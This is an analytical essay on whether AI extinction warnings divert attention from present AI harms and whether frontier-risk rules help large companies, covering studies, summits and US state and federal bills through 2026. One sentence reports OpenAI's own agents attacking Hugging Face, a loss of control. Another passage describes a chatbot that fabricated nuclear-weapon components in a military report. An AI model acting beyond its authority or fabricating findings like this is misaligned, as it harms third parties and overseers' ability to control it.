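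Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two sides more theoretically, arguing that existential risk can also accumulate from smaller harms, without a single decisive event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. For example, governments might come to depend on a few AI companies while fabricated material weakens elections and surveillance discourages dissent. A society might survive each of these harms alone, but together they could leave it unable to recover from a shock that it would once have withstood. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that people may hand control to AI systems piece by piece because competition rewards it.

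On this view, AI Now's concerns about concentrated power and surveillance become part of the study of existential risk. AI Now might object, since it holds that wrongful denial of benefits matters because of its effect on the claimant, whether or not it contributes to a later collapse. A regulator would also need to know which harms accumulate and which stay contained, or the view would make every harm equally urgent.

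AlgorithmWatch, a European rights group, takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to make AGI the sole focus because it believes highly capable models already urgently need governance.

Some writers close to the safety movement accept part of the blame for its isolation. In 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a technical community had warned of extinction before it built a coalition with broad appeal. Such a coalition would need issues like prices, wages and data centres, which AI Now campaigns on.

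## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

AI Now claims that warnings about extinction divert attention from harms already happening. Attention can mean public concern, news coverage, money or time on a legislature's calendar. People can worry about extinction without worrying less about present harms. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction can still run one about hiring software, though only a few stories fit on the front page. A ministry cannot spend the same money on both testing frontier models and hiring labour inspectors. Legislative time is probably the scarcest of these. Extinction warnings could therefore keep a discrimination bill from reaching a vote even if the public remains as worried about discrimination as before.

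The claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms is also a causal one. The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides it into two steps that each need evidence. Talk of extinction would have to cause something, such as more hype and investment or greater prominence for technology executives, and that would have to draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation of the first step, in which ChatGPT brought in the money and the rapid development that followed made more people afraid. It concedes that executives who fight regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

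### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results later.

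Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, another read about immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

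The table shows the main effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. The last column gives the P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
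| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

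The headlines made people rate AI about a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, for its ability to cause catastrophe. Their ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and rose in the first study. In the third study, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered the immediate harms more likely.

The one result that favours AI Now is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. Its adjusted P value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but that is no reason to ignore it. The third study is a better guide because it was larger, and it found a small rise. Working back from its reported figures, a fall of more than about 0.2 points would lie outside its margin of error. It did not repeat the second study exactly, since half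 of the second study's participants were British and all of the third's were American.

An experiment like this shows how a few headlines change individual opinions in the short run. The control group had lived through a year of public argument about extinction, so the study measures the effect of five more headlines, which may be small compared with the effect of the first few hundred. Rating scales also let people mark everything as serious. The first two studies also asked participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

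A survey also cannot show who decides what a minister reads or which bill a committee takes up. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that takes existential risk seriously, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

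### Searches, grants and laws in 2023

Google searches provide some indirect evidence on whether talk of extinction drew interest away from AI Now and its allies. In the months after extinction became a political subject in the spring of 2023, searches for AI Now rose by 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much a series usually varies) compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and that spring. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 and for "algorithmic bias" by 0.5, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

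Interest in everything to do with AI was growing, so these searches could have risen even if talk of extinction was drawing attention away from present harms. A regression meant to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI as a whole shows no clear effect on searches for AI Now. In the same regression, more interest in existential risk went with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. The method assumes that no hidden cause drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely. Copyright is also a poor indicator, because most people who search for it aren't thinking about AI.

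The Ford Foundation increased its grants to two groups that work on present harms. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how long.

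So the organisations that complained of diversion were not short of money from these funders that year. But foundations take months to approve a grant, and Ford had backed both groups before, so its decisions in August 2023 may be weak evidence of how a new donor would have chosen. The grants are also separate from government research budgets and company spending, where testing a frontier model and studying a benefits algorithm are more likely to compete for the same money.

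Policymaking in the United States also fits the diversion claim badly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of frontier models. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy technology and election interference. But bills are easy to introduce, and AI Now's complaint is about laws that governments pass and enforce.

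### Britain's choices

AI Now's case is stronger in Britain. Sunak's government put £100 million into its frontier taskforce, and he boasted that this was "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". In early September 2023, about eight weeks before the summit, the government quietly disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, as Computer Weekly reported. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together.

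The summit's organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses, and that they did not mean to minimise those harms. A summit is a sensible place to discuss dangers that cross borders, but their answer would be more persuasive if Britain had been dealing with the other harms at home. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, one of the groups behind the open letter against the summit, said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to "error and bias on a massive scale".

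This is diversion in the limited sense that the government focused mostly on frontier risk when it chose what to discuss and fund. Nobody has shown that the £100 million would otherwise have gone to present harms, and the advisory board may have been disbanded for unrelated reasons. Later events also fit the diversion argument less well. When the British institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, the government cited security and economic growth. The American institute's new list of duties left out both discrimination and loss of control, which was a setback for people worried about extinction as well as for AI Now.

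### September 2026

A much larger test came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed him. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, TechCentral.ie reported.

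Within days the posts had drawn more than 100 million views on X, according to Ghaffary (2026), *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* later put the figure at 164.8 million. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, observed that the message was old but the public had become readier to believe it. The argument over whether to slow frontier development "dominated" technology policy in Washington that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

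AI Now's allies thought talk of extinction was diverting attention from present harms. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic wrote that people had become so fixated on hypothetical superintelligence that they were forgetting the harm AI was already doing. His main example was a near-disaster that spring, when an analyst in the US special operations command used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo and the chatbot falsely listed components of a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to support an interception before officials checked the report and called off the operation.

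An error by a flawed product had almost caused a clash between two nuclear powers, yet it probably drew far less attention than Coxon's posts. The Intercept complained in a 28 September headline that no one seemed to care. But CNN had broken the story on 18 September, at the height of the argument about extinction. Marcetic's article also links to pieces on AI's damage to education that The New York Times and The Washington Post published on 15 and 22 September. Reporters had not stopped covering present harms. His evidence better supports the weaker claim that such stories were getting less notice than they deserved.

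News stories about extinction also covered present harms. Tom's Guide reported critics' view that the warnings distracted from scams, disinformation, lost jobs and lost privacy. TechCentral.ie began with Coxon and then discussed the electricity and water that data centres take from ordinary people.

AI Now's own press list offers a small sample of the same coverage. It has 18 items dated 14 to 30 September that quote the institute's staff or carry their articles, and nine of the headlines are about extinction, doomsday or existential fear. They come from outlets including The Guardian, Nature, CNN and The Washington Post. AI Now chose what to include, but the list suggests that the extinction story did not silence the group. In many of these pieces, though, its staff were responding to a topic someone else had chosen. Khlaaf, for example, was able to raise present harms in Nature because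 a journalist had asked her about extinction. She said that unreliable AI in life-or-death settings worried her far more than AI wiping out humanity, which she called "fear-mongering".

### AI Now's campaign that autumn

In a Guardian article on 15 September, Kak said the doomsday headlines had let AI companies present themselves as the only ones able to solve problems they had created. In another that day, she called the upheaval a "really important policy opportunity and a policy window". Both can be true, but the second is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the diversion claim, because a debate that only drew attention away from AI Now's subjects would not have given it that opportunity.

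Kak's demands had not changed much. In late August, prosecutors from 47 states had announced a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion with Meta, which they accused of deliberately designing addictive products that harm children. She responded that fines after the damage were not enough and that the industry needed "rules of the road", according to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026). In September, a far larger audience was asking whether the industry needed rules.

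AI Now used the opening to organise, holding a People's AI Assembly on 19 October at Webster Hall in Manhattan with More Perfect Union, a media organisation. The speakers included Naomi Klein, Arundhati Roy and Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission. Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, who had recently banned AI from elementary and middle schools, told the audience that its spread was not inevitable. TechRadar's *Nothing has to be* reported that he also spoke about a US strike on a school in Iran that killed more than 150 people, in which a Pentagon investigation found that overreliance on AI tools had played a part. He also backed a large expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres.

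AI Now Institute's *Press* lists another 18 items between 8 October and 10 November, and none of their headlines is about whether AI will kill everyone. Seven are about the assembly or grew out of it. Others are about nurses' working conditions, data centres, climate pledges and the midterm elections. Items appeared about half as often as in late September, so the extinction scare had brought AI Now more press than its own subjects did. AI Now generated some of this coverage itself by holding an event with a famous mayor, which few groups working on present harms could do.

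Other campaigners had already found common ground. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, hosted a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September. According to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Senator Bernie Sanders used it to promote a moratorium on data centres and a public wealth fund that would share out the gains of AI companies. At the end of the month Michaël Trazzi of Stop The AI Race, a former AI safety researcher, joined organisers from tech workers', housing and climate groups to discuss a rally outside an OpenAI event. KALW's *CloseAI* (2026) described the rally's main demand as an end to the company's contracts with the military and with immigration enforcement. These events don't prove that the two concerns always help each other, but activists on both sides evidently thought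 that one audience could care about both.

### What goes into a bill

Crowding out would be easiest to understand in Congress, but the autumn of 2026 was a poor test of it. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and that by mid-September the chance of legislation before the midterms was almost gone. Because the debate about extinction produced no federal law, it cannot have taken another law's place on the statute book, though it may have used up hearings and staff time.

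A more specific worry is that a future federal law could leave out present harms. Brad Carson runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation with Anthropic's backing. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports his view that supporters of a federal law may have to compromise on whether it covers only existential risks, such as help with biological weapons, or also liability and children's use of chatbots. Carson did not say which way the compromise should go. But if negotiators give up present harms to win votes, extinction risk will have displaced them from the law, even if every voter still cares about both.

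Supporters of a law against catastrophic risk also tend to start with different priorities. After the Democrats' large gains in the November midterms, Wiblin listed measures that might win bipartisan support in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, including protecting model weights from theft, tighter export controls, whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches". Incident reports could help people harmed by existing products, depending on what counts as an incident, but little else on the list would help someone wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm.

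The evidence is against the claim that extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms, and there is little sign that the warnings deprived AI Now or its closest allies of funds or publicity. But when officials build an agenda around frontier risk, as Britain did in 2023, present harms can get a small share of the time and money, and the same could happen in a bargain over a federal bill. Whether that reduces action on present harms depends on what the officials would otherwise have done.

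Better data could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would need weekly counts of news stories on present harms in a fixed set of outlets, before and after May 2023 and September 2026. The number of stories matters more than their share, because adding extinction stories lowers the share even if outlets drop nothing. Researchers would also need data on government grants and company research budgets since 2021, sorted by purpose. For legislation, the best record would be successive drafts of the bills the new Congress takes up, along with who asked for each deletion. If sponsors remove provisions on liability or children's chatbots to save a frontier bill, that will be the clearest example yet of the crowding out AI Now describes.

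## Do companies gain from rules about extreme risk?

A federal law that didn't cover present harms could still restrain the largest developers. AI Now doubts this because it expects those developers to shape the law in their own favor.

A company can gain from regulation in two ways. In the older theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, an established firm welcomes strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. A compliance cost of $1 million is 0.1 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion training a model, but 10 per cent for one that spends $10 million. A company can also gain from a rule so weak that it changes nothing, if that rule prevents stronger ones.

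If frontier rules protect large developers from competition, we should expect those developers to back strict bills and small ones to bear the cost. If companies want weak rules, we should expect them to praise regulation in general but try to soften each bill, and strict proposals to fail while mild ones pass. People who see frontier rules as a real restraint expect large developers to resist binding duties, since the duties fall mainly on them.

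A company that wants a weak rule and a company that wants no rule will both lobby against a strict bill, so opposition alone is weak evidence of what a company wants. Better evidence is what the companies accepted afterwards, and whether fear of catastrophe helped or hindered them.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Much of the lobbying happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who had watched it. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, grantmakers, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, and a few worked in Britain or the European Union. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

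They counted industry influence as regulatory capture only if it led to a policy that harmed the public interest. By this definition, successful lobbying for a good law is not capture, and neither is a bad law that companies did nothing to cause.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others |
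| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or promote researchers whose work reaches officials |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold what they know, or release it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' expertise and social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for coverage or cultivate journalists |

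Some of what the interviewees described resembles AI Now's account. One researcher in AI ethics complained that attention to text and image generation left police, military and surveillance uses unexamined. Others said that company safety policies and the 2023 White House pledges had in effect set the agenda for regulation. But the arguments interviewees heard from companies opposed to regulation were about beating China, protecting innovation and keeping open-source models free of rules, not about extinction.

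The interviews also count against the moat theory. Most interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one said that barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because a firm that cannot afford the training run could not compete anyway. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

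The study records informed opinion and cannot measure influence. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through people they knew, and showed each interviewee a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The number of interviews that mentioned a channel is weak evidence of how much companies achieved through it. The interviewees also named 14 goals for regulation, so they would probably disagree about which outcomes harm the public. In early 2024, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI.

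Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 articles from around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. The most common kind was an effort to control the narrative, mainly by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. The count includes both successful and failed attempts at influence. Companies made the innovation argument throughout the AI Act negotiations, and the EU still passed the Act. The British and South Korean summits were mainly about safety, but if the pattern in the whole sample held for each event, the industry's most common argument there was still about innovation.

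### Who fought California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It was the first big American bill motivated by concern about extreme risk. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, many opponents called it a Trojan horse that would let the big AI companies capture regulation.

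Most of the big AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow progress and that the federal government should regulate AI instead, The Verge reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Google, organised a joint letter with allies that included the think tank R Street Institute. Their main complaint, in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), was that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", an argument AI Now rejects.

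Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill and said the decision was a "tough call". More than 125 actors, directors and musicians signed a letter supporting the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Accountable Tech, AI Now's partner in the 2023 policy framework, ran a petition that drew more than 7,000 signatures.

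Anthropic is the difficult case. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic was heavily involved in amending the bill, and that the changes made clear a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Fortune read the letter as neither support nor opposition, while Astral Codex Ten counted it as support. The letter reads most naturally as lukewarm support for a bill that Anthropic had already helped make less burdensome for companies.

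Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and Google publicly thanked him.

The moat theory fails for SB 1047, because three of the largest developers spent months trying to defeat the bill, which they would hardly have done if it had protected them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy paper that argues against central regulation of AI, similarly describes the whole technology industry as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition". It argues that large firms have done better by exploiting the rules that already exist.

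The theory that companies want weak rules fits the evidence better, since SB 1047, a strict proposal, died after lobbying by firms that had asked for regulation. AI Now points out in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) that Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against "a minor safety provision" in the bill. The charge of inconsistency is fair. But the bill existed because people feared catastrophe, and the companies wanted it gone, so in this case concern about extreme risk worked against them.

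### The milder law that passed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish information about how they manage safety. Anthropic endorsed it. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said the law, "if implemented correctly", would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* (2025), a press article, objected that the law neither specified the standards developers should follow nor required independent verification of their claims.

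So the strict bill failed and the mild one passed with industry's approval, as AI Now would predict. A more ordinary explanation is also possible, since legislators are likely to send a milder bill to a governor who has just vetoed one, whoever lobbies him. Amodei also has a reasonable argument for starting with transparency, since detailed rules written too early may turn into "safety theater".

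Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer and takes catastrophic risk seriously, found that argument hard to reconcile with Amodei's own forecasts. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* (2026), he noted that nearly three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and the passage of SB 53, while Amodei believed that extremely powerful AI might be one or two years away. A plan to begin with disclosure and add binding rules later therefore depended on governments suddenly becoming much faster. Hashim also accused Anthropic of watering down bills, and warned that such timid proposals made it easy to dismiss Amodei as a chief executive "crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor".

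This complaint is nearly the same as AI Now's, but it comes from someone who accepts that the danger is real. Brennan and colleagues had criticised a New York Times article in which Amodei called for a federal transparency law. They agreed that disclosure was necessary, but said that it must cover the whole AI industry and come with the bans and other measures in AI Now's own programme.

Colorado offers better support for AI Now's suspicion that companies find frontier rules easier to accept than rules about present harms. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the Act, and so did the US Justice Department. xAI had been the one large developer clearly in favour of SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk, which Musk supported. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act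 in May 2026 with a law based on notices to the people affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". One company's behaviour is weak evidence, and xAI may have had particular objections to Colorado's wording.

### The fight over state laws

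The longest fight has been over pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. No general federal AI law existed to replace them.

Kak testified against the clause to a U.S. House subcommittee on 21 May. She gave two examples of systems that she said people don't use themselves but others use on them. One cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas, and the other falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. She said that about half of state AI bills concerned deepfakes, and that states had acted on deepfakes well before Congress did. Disclosure laws like those the states were passing should be "the floor, not the ceiling", according to the hearing record.

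Her opponents used the moat theory to argue against state AI laws. John Joyce, a Republican congressman, counted more than 1,000 state AI bills since January and said that small firms would struggle with fifty sets of rules while large ones could afford to comply. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had also signed the letter against SB 1047, asked Congress to impose the moratorium. The argument about small firms has some merit, since fifty different rulebooks do cost a start-up proportionally more. But the US Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium on behalf of hundreds of businesses, and one strict federal law would serve small firms as well as no law would, yet the House clause did not include one.

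AI Now worried more about what might follow the moratorium than about the moratorium itself. In their June 2025 article, Brennan and colleagues warned of "an industry-scripted federal standard" that would require some basic disclosure and forbid states from requiring more. The article's subtitle calls weak regulation "as bad as none". They cited facial recognition as a precedent. When campaigners began to demand bans on police use of it in 2019, several technology companies said they favoured regulation, and Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that relied on optional audits and consultation.

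The claim in the subtitle is true only of some weak laws. A weak law can be worse than none if it stops states from passing stronger ones, but otherwise it is at least a start. SB 53, for example, did not stop California from passing two more laws on AI audits a year later.

The Senate struck the clause on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this a clear rejection, but argues that the pressure to centralise power over AI persists. The next attempts bear that out:

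- In November 2025 supporters of pre-emption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, with Trump's backing. Republicans dropped it in early December, as Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, reported.
- On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.
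- On 4 June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that paired federal rules for AI developers with a three-year block on state laws about developing AI models.

The June draft was close to what AI Now had predicted a year earlier. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) that "Big Tech is celebrating" it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

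Frontier-risk politics would most plausibly benefit large companies through a deal in Congress that cancels state AI laws. The companies have little to gain from a duty to publish safety plans, which costs them a little money. But they could gain a great deal if Congress offered that duty in exchange for cancelling state laws, because they would no longer have to deal with fifty legislatures. A politician who cares most about catastrophe might accept the trade because a single national rule for the largest models looks like progress.

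So far Congress has refused the trade. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers who use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, so it would not apply to a typical start-up. It would leave in place state laws on those who deploy or use AI, along with protections for children. Its original text barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) listed the outline among a series of setbacks for the technology industry. The industry's trade association had argued that a single national rule would save the government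 $600 billion by 2035, an estimate that rests on the association's own assumptions.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was still reworking the bill at the start of December and might go ahead without Obernolte. The companies had tried to get a law that AI Now would call captured but had not succeeded, at least in Congress. By Wei and colleagues' definition, that is influence without capture. The executive order differs because it put federal money and lawyers behind the industry's position without a vote.

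### Allies against pre-emption

AI Now correctly predicted that the campaign against the moratorium might produce "unconventional alliances". In May 2025 EPIC joined more than 140 organisations in a letter that mentioned both discrimination and "the unpredictable safety risks posed by this nascent industry" (EPIC, 2025). When the June 2026 draft bill appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, released a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers of both parties opposed any pre-emption. In the same week, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected that the bill left out civil rights, as Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported. AI Now and its co-signatories told Congress in a separate joint letter, published by Check My Ads, to "set a strong federal floor, and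 let the states build on it".

The alliance makes sense because a broad pre-emption law would remove both kinds of state law. California, New York and Illinois had passed the country's strictest laws on frontier models, and other states had laws on deepfakes, hiring and health insurance. AI Now had a further reason to oppose pre-emption, because states and towns decide whether to allow data centres. Its guide for local campaigners, *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, covers this subject.

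A narrower bill could split the allies. If a final FRONTIER Act set demanding rules for the largest models, safety groups might accept some limits on state frontier laws in return, while AI Now would see little in it for workers or patients. In November 2026 the National Governors Association took a position that points towards a division in which Washington would handle national and international risks and states would govern the use of AI in the fields they already oversee, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported. That might suit both camps if the division held. Much depends on how courts would read the word "developer", since a broad reading could let a company that builds hiring software claim protection from a state discrimination law.

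### Rules that companies welcomed

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent evaluation. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models and systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (2026), Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813, presented it as a response to dangers that "pose real threats to humanity". The industry had fought a bill on catastrophic AI risk two years earlier, but in the summer of 2026 staff of a California State Assembly committee wrote that companies "increasingly support requirements for independent evaluation of advanced AI systems".

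That support counts against the simple view that large developers always resist binding rules. Whether it is a sign of capture depends on the audits. Under the summer version of SB 813, a new state commission would write the standards, which is better than leaving them to the companies. Wei and colleagues' interviewees still thought auditors were vulnerable to capture, since auditors depend on the firms they examine and meet their staff at the same conferences. The register addresses part of that worry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, describes a deeper worry, that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it, and haste makes this worse. It will take a few years of audits, including some failed ones, to find out whether the companies welcomed this system because it was sound or because it was easy to comply with.

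The sponsors of the three strict state frontier laws showed how strongly legislators are drawn to rely on company expertise when they asked the companies to write a rule themselves. On 3 September 2026, in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) asked the frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for slowing development that third parties could verify. They said that this would not replace legislation and that events might move faster than government.

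OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This was a change, since in June 2025 Brennan and colleagues had described the company as proposing that any federal requirements be voluntary. Its preference for national rules was not new. Kwon had given it as a reason to reject SB 1047, and a company spokesperson had repeated it about SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, in the July before the September call, could explain the change, because a company that has just lost control of its systems has reason to want its rivals under the same rules. The change could equally be an attempt to settle on a federal law before the states passed tougher ones.

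OpenAI's attitude to a federal minimum that states could exceed would help tell these apart. A company that mainly wants safety has no strong reason to oppose stricter state laws, beyond the nuisance of complying with several. When OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published a policy essay that autumn, Kate Brennan dismissed it as a private company advocating for its own benefit and called it "ahistorical at best and harmful at worst", in a comment listed by the AI Now Institute. The self-interest is obvious enough, but a legislator can't judge a particular proposal by it.

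### Who pays the critics

AI Now refuses corporate money, which protects it from the most direct conflict of interest, but it relies on foundations that have their own opinions about technology. The foundations that support it and its allies have generally wanted more attention to present harms. It would be odd to treat funding for work on catastrophe as a source of bias but not this funding.

The catastrophic-risk side has relied heavily for money on Open Philanthropy, which has been the field's largest funder. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also invested early in Anthropic. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said such posts exist because government has technology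 jobs that it either cannot fund or can fill only if somebody outside pays.

A fellow whose salary a donor pays can change which risks a senator hears about first, and this deserves the same scrutiny as agenda-setting by companies. It is weaker evidence that the fellows serve the industry. Much of the movement that Open Philanthropy funds supported SB 1047, while Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, opposed it. Wei and colleagues are part of this policy world, since all four were affiliated with Harvard or with RAND, a research organisation that runs its own technology policy fellowship. They took industry influence seriously enough to list 15 ways it works.

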